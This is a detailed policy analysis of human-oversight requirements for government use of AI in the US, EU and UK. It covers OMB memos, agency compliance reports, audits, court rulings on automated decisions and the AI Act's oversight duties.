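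If an agency replaces the model with fixed rules, the tool no longer meets the American definition of AI, and probably not the European one, even if the rules are less accurate. The people flagged would be no better off, though other law, such as appeal rights and data-protection rules, may still protect them. A rule meant to guard against bad automated decisions seems to me badly aimed if it lets an agency avoid review by using cruder software. Canada's approach is better.

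### Should the trigger be narrow?

The main argument for a narrow trigger is that reviewers have limited time. For example, an agency with 20 reviewers who each have 35 hours a week would have 700 hours for reviews. If they checked 1,400 decisions to stop benefits each week, they could spend half an hour on each. If they also had to approve 7,000 changes of address, the average would fall to five minutes, which is plenty for an address but probably too little for a decision that could leave someone without rent money.

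Federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute. A rule that required the same review for an email filter and a fraud model would waste a lot of effort and give agencies good reason to lobby against it. New York's first repeal followed similar complaints. According to the Manhattan Institute, the sponsor's memorandum cited concerns that parts of the 2024 law were unnecessarily burdensome.

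Someone must decide which uses fall under a narrow trigger, and that person usually works for the organization that wants to use the tool. M-25-21 encourages agencies to give responsibility for assessing and accepting risk to officials who are accountable for the AI project's results. Those officials know the tool best, but they may also have promised savings from it, and a finding of "not high-impact" spares them much testing and paperwork.

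Canada's scoring system looks more objective but has the same weakness, because the department answers the questions about itself. Staff who don't know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. On a question about risk, not knowing the answer can therefore lower a system's level. A more cautious questionnaire would give unknown answers the highest score, so that the department had a reason to find out.

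A better arrangement than reviewing everything would combine a broad initial screening, duties that increase with risk, and someone outside the project who can overturn the risk rating. Canada has the first two. It also requires departments to publish their assessments, even for Level I systems, and to get an outside expert's review from Level II upwards, so a journalist or rival expert can at least dispute the answers. On paper, the EU has the strongest outside check, because a regulator can reclassify a system and fine its provider.

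The American check is weaker, because the agency's own chief AI officer is the main person who can reverse a determination. Publishing determinations helps only when an official makes one. An official who decides at the start that the fraud score is not a principal basis for anything could argue that the presumption never applied, so there was nothing to rebut. The tool should still appear in the agency's public inventory of AI uses, but the agency may never have to explain why nobody is checking it.

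## What US civilian agencies must do, and whether they have complied

A federal benefits agency that accepts that its fraud model is high-impact must carry out seven minimum practices or stop using the model. In memo M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to implement and document the practices. Intelligence agencies are exempt. The Department of Defense must apply the practices outside its national security systems but doesn't have to list its AI uses. M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), an article in FedScoop, a government technology trade news site. OMB does not appear to have revised it since.

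### The seven practices

M-25-21 requires an agency to do the following for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to limit its risks. An agency without access to a vendor's model can send it queries and check the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor the system in use, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible".
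4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The human review in the third practice means checking how the system performs overall, so an agency can do it without anyone reading an individual benefit recipient's file.

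### Training, oversight and appeals

Operators must have regular training on the specific system they use, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. Each agency decides how often to provide it. M-25-21 also calls for "assessment" of operators but sets no pass mark or minimum hours, so an agency could probably comply with a short annual course on how to read the model's scores.

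The practice on human oversight consists of two sentences and a footnote. The word "suitable" in the first sentence leaves agencies a lot of discretion. The second sentence requires a fail-safe to limit significant harm, but only when that is practicable and fits existing agency practice. Under the footnote, agencies are to work out appropriate oversight even for safety mechanisms that have to act before anyone can approve them.

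M-25-21 doesn't settle whether a person must approve each decision. A benefits agency could have caseworkers read every file its model flags before stopping a payment, or have a supervisor check only the monthly totals, and describe either arrangement as suitable. The memo also sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the agency to show reviewers the wage records as well as the model's score. The word "intervention" implies that somebody can overrule the model, but the agency chooses who.

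OMB had some reason to keep the wording general. The same two sentences cover software that helps doctors read colonoscopies and models that assess the risk posed by asylum seekers, and a rule of ten minutes per decision would make little sense for either. But OMB could have let agencies choose their own review arrangements while requiring them to write down who reviews what, and why that is enough.

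M-25-21's practice on appeals gives a human reviewer a clearer role in individual cases. An agency can extend an appeals process it already has, and the process should not burden people unnecessarily. The memo doesn't define "timely", require payments to continue during an appeal, or bar the official who approved a decision from reviewing it. It also doesn't require the agency to tell someone whose payments have stopped that AI was involved. Other laws may fill some of these gaps for particular benefits.

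### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

The previous memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), was more specific about people. The table compares it with its replacement. The 2024 memorandum's duties on notice, appeals and human alternatives applied only to rights-impacting AI.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
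|---|---|---|
| Training | Must help staff combat problems such as automation bias | Doesn't mention automation bias |
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify decisions the AI may not make without additional oversight | Oversight must be "suitable" |
| Fail-safe | Required when immediate human intervention is impracticable | Required when practicable and consistent with existing practice |
| Notice | Agencies must tell people when use of AI results in a decision against them | No such duty |
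| Human alternative | People can opt out of the AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Appeals | If an appeal is impossible, agencies must create another form of human oversight | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
| Review of the system | At least yearly, and after significant changes | Periodic, "where feasible" |

Under the old oversight duty, an agency would have had to list the decisions its model couldn't make alone, and an auditor could have compared that list with what staff actually did.

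OMB also changed when agencies need a fail-safe. M-24-10 required one specifically when a person couldn't step in quickly enough, but M-25-21 lets an agency go without one by arguing that it is impracticable. This looks like a mistake, because systems that act too fast for human approval probably need a fail-safe most.

M-24-10's notice requirement would have helped the woman in the benefits example more than its requirement to let people opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative. The memo gave the denial of benefits as an example of a decision that required notice, and the notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about appeals. Agencies didn't have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship.

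Much of the rest survived. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. The original deadline was 1 December 2024, so the replacement effectively gave them 16 more months.

### Pilots, waivers and reclassification

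An agency that can't meet a minimum practice, or doesn't want to, has several options before it has to switch the system off.

Under M-25-21, an agency can run a system as a pilot without following the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out, with enough notice to decide. The memo doesn't say how large or long a pilot can be. The chief AI officer has to keep central records of the certifications but doesn't have to publish them. M-24-10 had no general exemption for pilots, although it excluded controlled testing and let agencies ask OMB for up to an extra year to comply.

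The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, and can't delegate that power. After a risk assessment specific to the system, the officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, a hospital might argue that waiting for an independent review would keep a useful alarm switched off. OMB doesn't have to approve the waiver, but the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that it is still valid.

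Agencies have published very few waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Other offices state that they have none, as the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs does on its page *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

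The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, but an agency can also avoid the requirements by finding that a system isn't high-impact, which is easier than getting a waiver. That finding exempts the system from all seven practices, and an official junior to the chief AI officer can make it. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and it covers only the practices it names.

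The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged such findings in August 2026. As FedScoop reported, OPM advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM thought agencies had been too cautious in treating all AI in hiring as high-impact. It also reminded them that they can still use a tool labeled high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarize and recommend candidates, and so influence who gets a job, without any of the safeguards.

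OPM describes human review more precisely than M-25-21's oversight practice does, but it uses that description to explain why the minimum practices don't apply. An agency that follows this advice doesn't have to train the official, test the tool or monitor whether the official reads the data.

If a high-impact system does not meet the requirements and no exemption applies, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. M-25-21 sets no penalty for keeping it running.

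### What agencies reported after the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after 3 April 2026, and its article describes 15 of them. The sample is too uneven to calculate a compliance rate, but the answers show that agencies treated the same deadline differently.

| Agency | What it reported or posted |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said all practices were in place for its one high-impact use, and that it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
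| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
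| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but published no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply or post an updated inventory |

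Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because officials had known the deadline was coming. The department's high-impact tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

The inventories cover more agencies than FedScoop's article, but they exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and each agency describes its own systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (15 April 2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, about 12 per cent of the total. More than 85 per cent of those in full use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases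 in 2025* (2026) counted 56 reporting agencies, while Brookings counted 41.

An independent register, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, sorts the agencies' answers from OMB's file. These are its figures for the fields closest to the three practices about people:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
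| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column may understate compliance. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to fill in these fields only for fully deployed systems, and the file appears to predate the VA's April update. A blank doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. But even among the 128 uses with an answer about appeals, agencies reported an established process for only one in eight.

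The number of high-impact uses also depends on how agencies classify them. The VA accounts for 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, reported 447 uses of AI and called two of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 uses across government that were presumed high-impact "but determined not to be". Many agencies explained that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Homeland Security gave that reason for ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, according to FedScoop. The department said the tool's outputs were limited to standardized address data, but an address can determine which home an officer visits.

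Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that most of those under the stricter rules in 2024 had not been reclassified by 2025. The stricter rules still covered 175 of them but no longer covered 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Another eight uses came under the stricter rules in 2025.

### A licence-plate tool at Homeland Security

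Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, has a high-impact tool called "License Plate Capture and Analysis", which the department said became operational in September 2025. In the earlier version of the tool's inventory entry, every safeguard field read "in-progress".

In July 2026, three months after the deadline, the department posted an update. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that ICE had changed the tool's status back to pilot without explaining why and had deleted all the safeguard information. As a pilot, the tool could be exempt from the minimum practices. The public can't tell whether it is now limited in scale and duration, as the exemption requires.

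If the tool reads a B as an 8, an officer could stop the wrong car. The most useful human check would be for the officer to compare the photograph with the plate number before acting. The safeguard fields wouldn't show whether ICE requires this even if ICE had completed them all. OMB asks agencies in its guidance whether operators have had training, whether the system has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal, but not who checks the output, what they see, how long they have or how often they overrule the system. An agency can therefore fill in every safeguard field without disclosing whether a person approves anything. An official could volunteer this in the description, but descriptions are typically one sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

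Other changes in the July update were just as hard to interpret. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason, and deleted safeguard information it had previously entered. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called "Answer Engine" as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

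ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended, so its retirement may not be evidence that the minimum practices work.

### What the auditors found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can look beyond the inventories. The VA told FedScoop in April that it had complied with OMB's requirements. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on 11 June, examined two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department had not classified either as high-impact, although clinicians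 were using them to document patient care.

The inspector general's staff analyzed 135 prompts that VA employees had shared. TechTarget reported that 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient care. The prompts show that the department's classification missed a real medical use. They were not a random sample, so they can't show how much of the chatbots' use was clinical.

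A busy doctor who reads and signs a note drafted by a chatbot is a human in the loop, but could still miss an allergy the draft left out or a symptom the patient never mentioned. The VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the output, so it was unlikely to learn how often this happened. According to CDO Magazine, investigators found that VA leaders had prioritized wider access and considered some safeguards impractical. The inspector general recommended classifying the chatbots as high-impact, and the VA agreed with the recommendations.

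The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses in April. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 required large agencies to have a board by July 2025. There is some reason to doubt the agency's April report, because it backs loans to small businesses, and AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions on federal loans is presumed to be high-impact.

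Homeland Security's problems also began before the 2026 deadline. An audit covered in Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* found 13 AI uses that the department had documented at least a year late. The department's inspector general also found no standard process for checking that AI systems followed federal guidelines.

According to ExecutiveGov, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined in 2026 how well OMB's guidance dealt with privacy risks and recommended more advice on evaluating AI models and measuring their performance. GAO does not appear to have published a government-wide audit of whether agencies follow the minimum practices. Such an audit would have to check whether anyone reviews what the 445 high-impact systems produce.

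## Human oversight duties in European Union and British law

An American whose benefit stops because nobody checked a fraud score cannot sue under M-25-21. In the European Union she could rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds public agencies as well as companies. The EU's AI Act will add duties for the organizations that make and use high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 in February 2026 with a rule that makes it easier to automate decisions.

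### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the regulation for every member state. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 applies only if:

1. there is a decision,
2. it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, and
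3. it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Stopping someone's benefit plainly meets the first and third conditions, so a dispute about welfare will usually be about the second, whether the agency's decision was solely automated. It was not if a caseworker was meaningfully involved.

Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if the person affected never objects. The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will usually need a law that authorizes the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something such a law might authorize.

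Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least have the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorized by law, but the CJEU held that the authorizing law must include them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

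An agency can therefore comply either by having a caseworker actually decide each case or by getting a law passed that lets software stop payments and gives recipients a human review if they ask for one. That review doesn't help recipients who miss the letter notifying them of the decision.

### When a score is already a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, rather than SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

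The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people in OQ's position would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

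This makes it much harder to escape the rule by calling a score advisory, as an American official can try to do under M-25-21's "principal basis" test. Whether the rule applies depends on how strongly the later decision follows the score, but the CJEU named no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, noted that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A benefits claimant would need similar evidence, such as records of how often investigators opened the files a model had flagged.

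It is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that builds its own model. SCHUFA sold its scores to others, and much of the court's reasoning was about the resulting gap in legal protection, since the buyers lacked the information a claimant would want. An agency with its own model has that information, so a court might focus on whether the caseworker's review was real.

### What the person can find out

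The CJEU's next major ruling on automated scores, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the GDPR's right of access. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If trade secrets prevent disclosure, the material can be examined in a private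 hearing, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A Robodebt recipient with this right could have asked how the department calculated the debt and learned about income averaging. But the right is strongest for solely automated decisions, so an agency that can show a caseworker made the decision may have to explain less about its software.

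### A review that was only symbolic

Article 22 does not say how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question on 4 April 2023, in a case about several drivers who lost much of their income when Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. There had been no personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. Uber had called the deactivations final and irreversible, according to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati.

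Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal judges found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) stresses that this finding rested on the facts of the case. Another company could win with better evidence that its reviews are substantive. The judgment binds no court outside the Netherlands, but the GDPR has the same wording across the EU. A benefits agency whose staff approve stop-payment letters in bulk could therefore face the same argument.

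### What the AI Act will require

Article 22 is about individual decisions, while the AI Act regulates the systems behind them and divides oversight duties between two organizations. The provider, usually a vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the Act's word for the body that uses a system under its own authority, must assign people to oversee it.

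The provider's duty is in Article 14. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify steps for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
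- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The provider of a benefits system could meet the oversight duty with a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, if that suited the risk. An official wouldn't have to approve every letter.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also:

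- monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them

A public agency may not use an unregistered system if the Act requires it to be in the EU's database. The notice to affected people resembles one that OMB dropped from its American rules in 2025. Otherwise agencies can organize their staff as they like, and Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review.

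A public body also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. Under *Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, it must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for the Act, but doesn't need the regulator to approve them before it starts using the system.

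### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's most demanding human check applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's name by comparing a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two can come from different organizations, and one can be the person operating the system.

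The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A government that wants to keep the exception narrow has to do so in its own law.

Police who use the exception still face a weaker limit when they search recorded footage for a suspect. Article 26 forbids them to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. They also need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. One officer's check could satisfy the ban on relying solely on the output, though after the Uber judgment the check would need to be real.

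### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days beforehand. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed for its use in Annex III, such as benefits, policing or migration | 2 December 2027 |
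| Part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Meant for public authorities and on the market or in use before the relevant date above | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

The extra time in the last row applies to a type and model of system, so later copies also qualify. If a vendor first sold an eligibility tool in November 2027, an agency could apparently install the same version in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

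The European Union did not change Articles 14 and 26 but relaxed some related duties. Agencies can reuse parts of their data-protection assessment in the rights assessment. The Act's general duty on AI literacy now requires organizations only to take measures that support their staff's learning, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Agencies must still assign oversight to competent people once Article 26 applies.

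A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. It was still under negotiation in April 2026, when member states received the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

### Who supervises public bodies, and can they be fined?

Which authority supervises an agency's AI depends on what the agency uses it for. The European Commission's *Article 74* assigns most police, migration and justice uses to data-protection authorities, or to other bodies that meet the same conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions. Each country chooses the market surveillance authority for AI systems used in welfare. If the same company makes both the welfare AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office may supervise that company, but the welfare agency normally stays under its national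 regulator.

Countries had to designate these authorities by August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a central contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations weren't final. Some of the other 19 may have had a regulator that the Commission hadn't yet listed. A missing contact matters because anyone who suspects a breach can complain to these authorities.

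The Act allows fines of up to €15 million for a deployer that breaches Article 26, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher. Under the amended penalty rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each country decides how far its regulator can fine public authorities. One government could expose its welfare agency to the full amount while another exempts all public bodies. Article 27 isn't in the list of duties that carry these fines, so a penalty for skipping the rights assessment would have to come from national rules.

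### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026.

A British agency no longer needs to meet one of the three EU exceptions to make most solely automated decisions. It can let software decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, as calling this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

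Tighter rules still apply to sensitive data, according to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. An agency that compares wage records therefore has more freedom to automate than one that assesses disability claims from medical files.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament used the same words for the police, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). This puts the idea behind the Uber ruling into statute, but the Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can settle that question for particular kinds of case by regulation.

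The ICO published its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, on 31 March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the regulator's approach as requiring that a person be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. However careful they were, an official who read the file only after a payment had stopped would fail that test.

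The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected final guidance in the summer. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO planned to withdraw its older guidance only once the new version was final. The ICO's May draft of its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement.

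### One officer and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose that in one month a welfare officer receives 1,000 recommendations to stop a payment. She spends about two minutes on each, confirming 988 and rejecting 12. All the payments involve ordinary wage data.

The reviewer's 98.8 per cent confirmation rate on its own is weak evidence that she reviewed poorly. If the model made 12 mistakes and she found them all, her review was excellent. But suppose an auditor rechecks the files and finds 80 mistakes, including the 12 she rejected, which means she caught 15 per cent of them. The auditor also learns that she rarely opened the wage records and that her manager discouraged rejections.

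A court could well find her review symbolic under Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency's decisions would then be solely automated, and therefore unlawful unless a statute authorizes them and provides safeguards. If a vendor produced the recommendations, claimants have a second argument under the SCHUFA ruling, because a recommendation that staff follow 988 times in 1,000 seems to play a determining role. That argument might succeed even against the excellent reviewer, which would be a strange result. The better reading is that an officer who checks the wage records herself and agrees with the model isn't drawing strongly on it.

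Once the AI Act's duties apply, the vendor may be compliant, because its system has a reject button, shows the records to anyone who opens them and comes with a warning about automation bias. The agency is more likely to be in breach, under Article 26, since an officer whose manager discourages rejections hardly has the necessary authority and support. The agency's logs might reveal the pattern if they record how long she had each file open. But the Act doesn't make a high confirmation rate a breach, and Article 26 doesn't reverse the 68 wrong decisions she approved.

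In Britain, decisions that received only a symbolic review would count as solely automated, but the agency could still make them lawfully if it offered the safeguards. A recipient could ask for a human to reconsider the decision, and that person would have to do more than the officer did.

| Law | If her review is genuine | If it is symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply | Unlawful without an exception, usually a statute with safeguards |
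| AI Act, once in force | Vendor and agency probably comply | Vendor may comply; agency probably doesn't |
| British law | Articles 22A to 22D impose no safeguards | Lawful with safeguards |

An advantage of the British reform is that an agency can admit that software makes the decisions and assign its staff to the cases people contest. In the EU, an agency without an authorizing statute has a strong reason to pretend that its reviews are meaningful, because otherwise it has to stop automating the decisions. The British approach is worse for recipients who, like many under Robodebt, don't contest anything.

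### Is it enough to make oversight possible?

A common objection to Article 14 is that it requires designers to make oversight possible but doesn't ensure that it works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice failures. Better systems may therefore be harder to supervise. The essay criticized the draft of Article 14 for ignoring such problems. The final text does name automation bias, but it only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it, and the officer could be aware of it and still confirm 988 recommendations.

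Vendors can't stop an agency from setting a quota or hiring too few reviewers, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for the design and leave staffing to Article 26. But that article also deals with what goes into oversight, such as training and authority, and doesn't require the agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Practitioners interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warned that oversight also depends on a person knowing when to question the system.

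The two-person rule for biometrics shows that lawmakers could have set stricter requirements for other high-risk systems. It forbids action on a match until two qualified people have confirmed it. Extending the rule to every high-risk system would be expensive, though, and two officials in a hurry can approve a wrong match almost as easily as one.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 offers a more promising route. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an auditor would check whether the system has a stop button and whether the manual mentions automation bias. In an experiment, the auditor could slip 50 recommendations known to be wrong into the officer's queue, with no real payments at stake, and count how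 many she rejects. At her current rate, she would reject seven or eight.

The Commission has yet to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and European standards bodies are still working on the technical standards. Those documents will probably matter more than the wording of the Act, because the law presumes that a provider following an official harmonized standard complies with the requirements it covers. If the standard is a checklist, a vendor could satisfy Article 14 with a system whose reviewers miss 68 of 80 errors.

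## Rules for civil servants who use generative AI

The European and British laws on automated decisions protect people whose cases an agency is deciding. Civil servants also use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, for work that may not involve a claimant, such as emails, briefing notes and computer programs. For this work, the human-authorization requirement usually comes from staff guidance, and the person who has to check the output is usually the one who asked for it.

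### What the reviewer approves

Suppose an official at a benefits agency has a 40-page file on a woman whose payments are under review. He asks a chatbot for a summary, reads it and forwards it to his manager, who decides to stop the payments. The summary is clear and about the right woman, and the official has approved it as a text, but he has approved its facts only if he compared it with the file. The manager has approved stopping the payments, probably assuming that someone else had checked the facts.

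Some kinds of output are harder to check than others. A reviewer can look up the claims in a draft letter one at a time. But a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the page showing that the woman's extra wages were back pay, so the reviewer has to read the file too. To check an analysis, the reviewer needs the data and the method, because a wrong formula can give a plausible total, as income averaging did under Robodebt. Code can pass its tests and still contain a security hole.

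An instruction to "review the output" could mean any of these checks.

### The rules in four countries

Britain's AI Playbook, which the UK Government (2025) published in February, requires people to validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. Teams should design and document the stages at which someone does a meaningful review. They should treat an output about a person as a "statistically informed guess", and record the data source and the AI system behind any conclusion. Where a service affects someone's legal rights, AI may only support a human decision-maker. The playbook still relies on Article 22, which Britain replaced in February 2026, so officials who follow the playbook are now stricter than the law requires.

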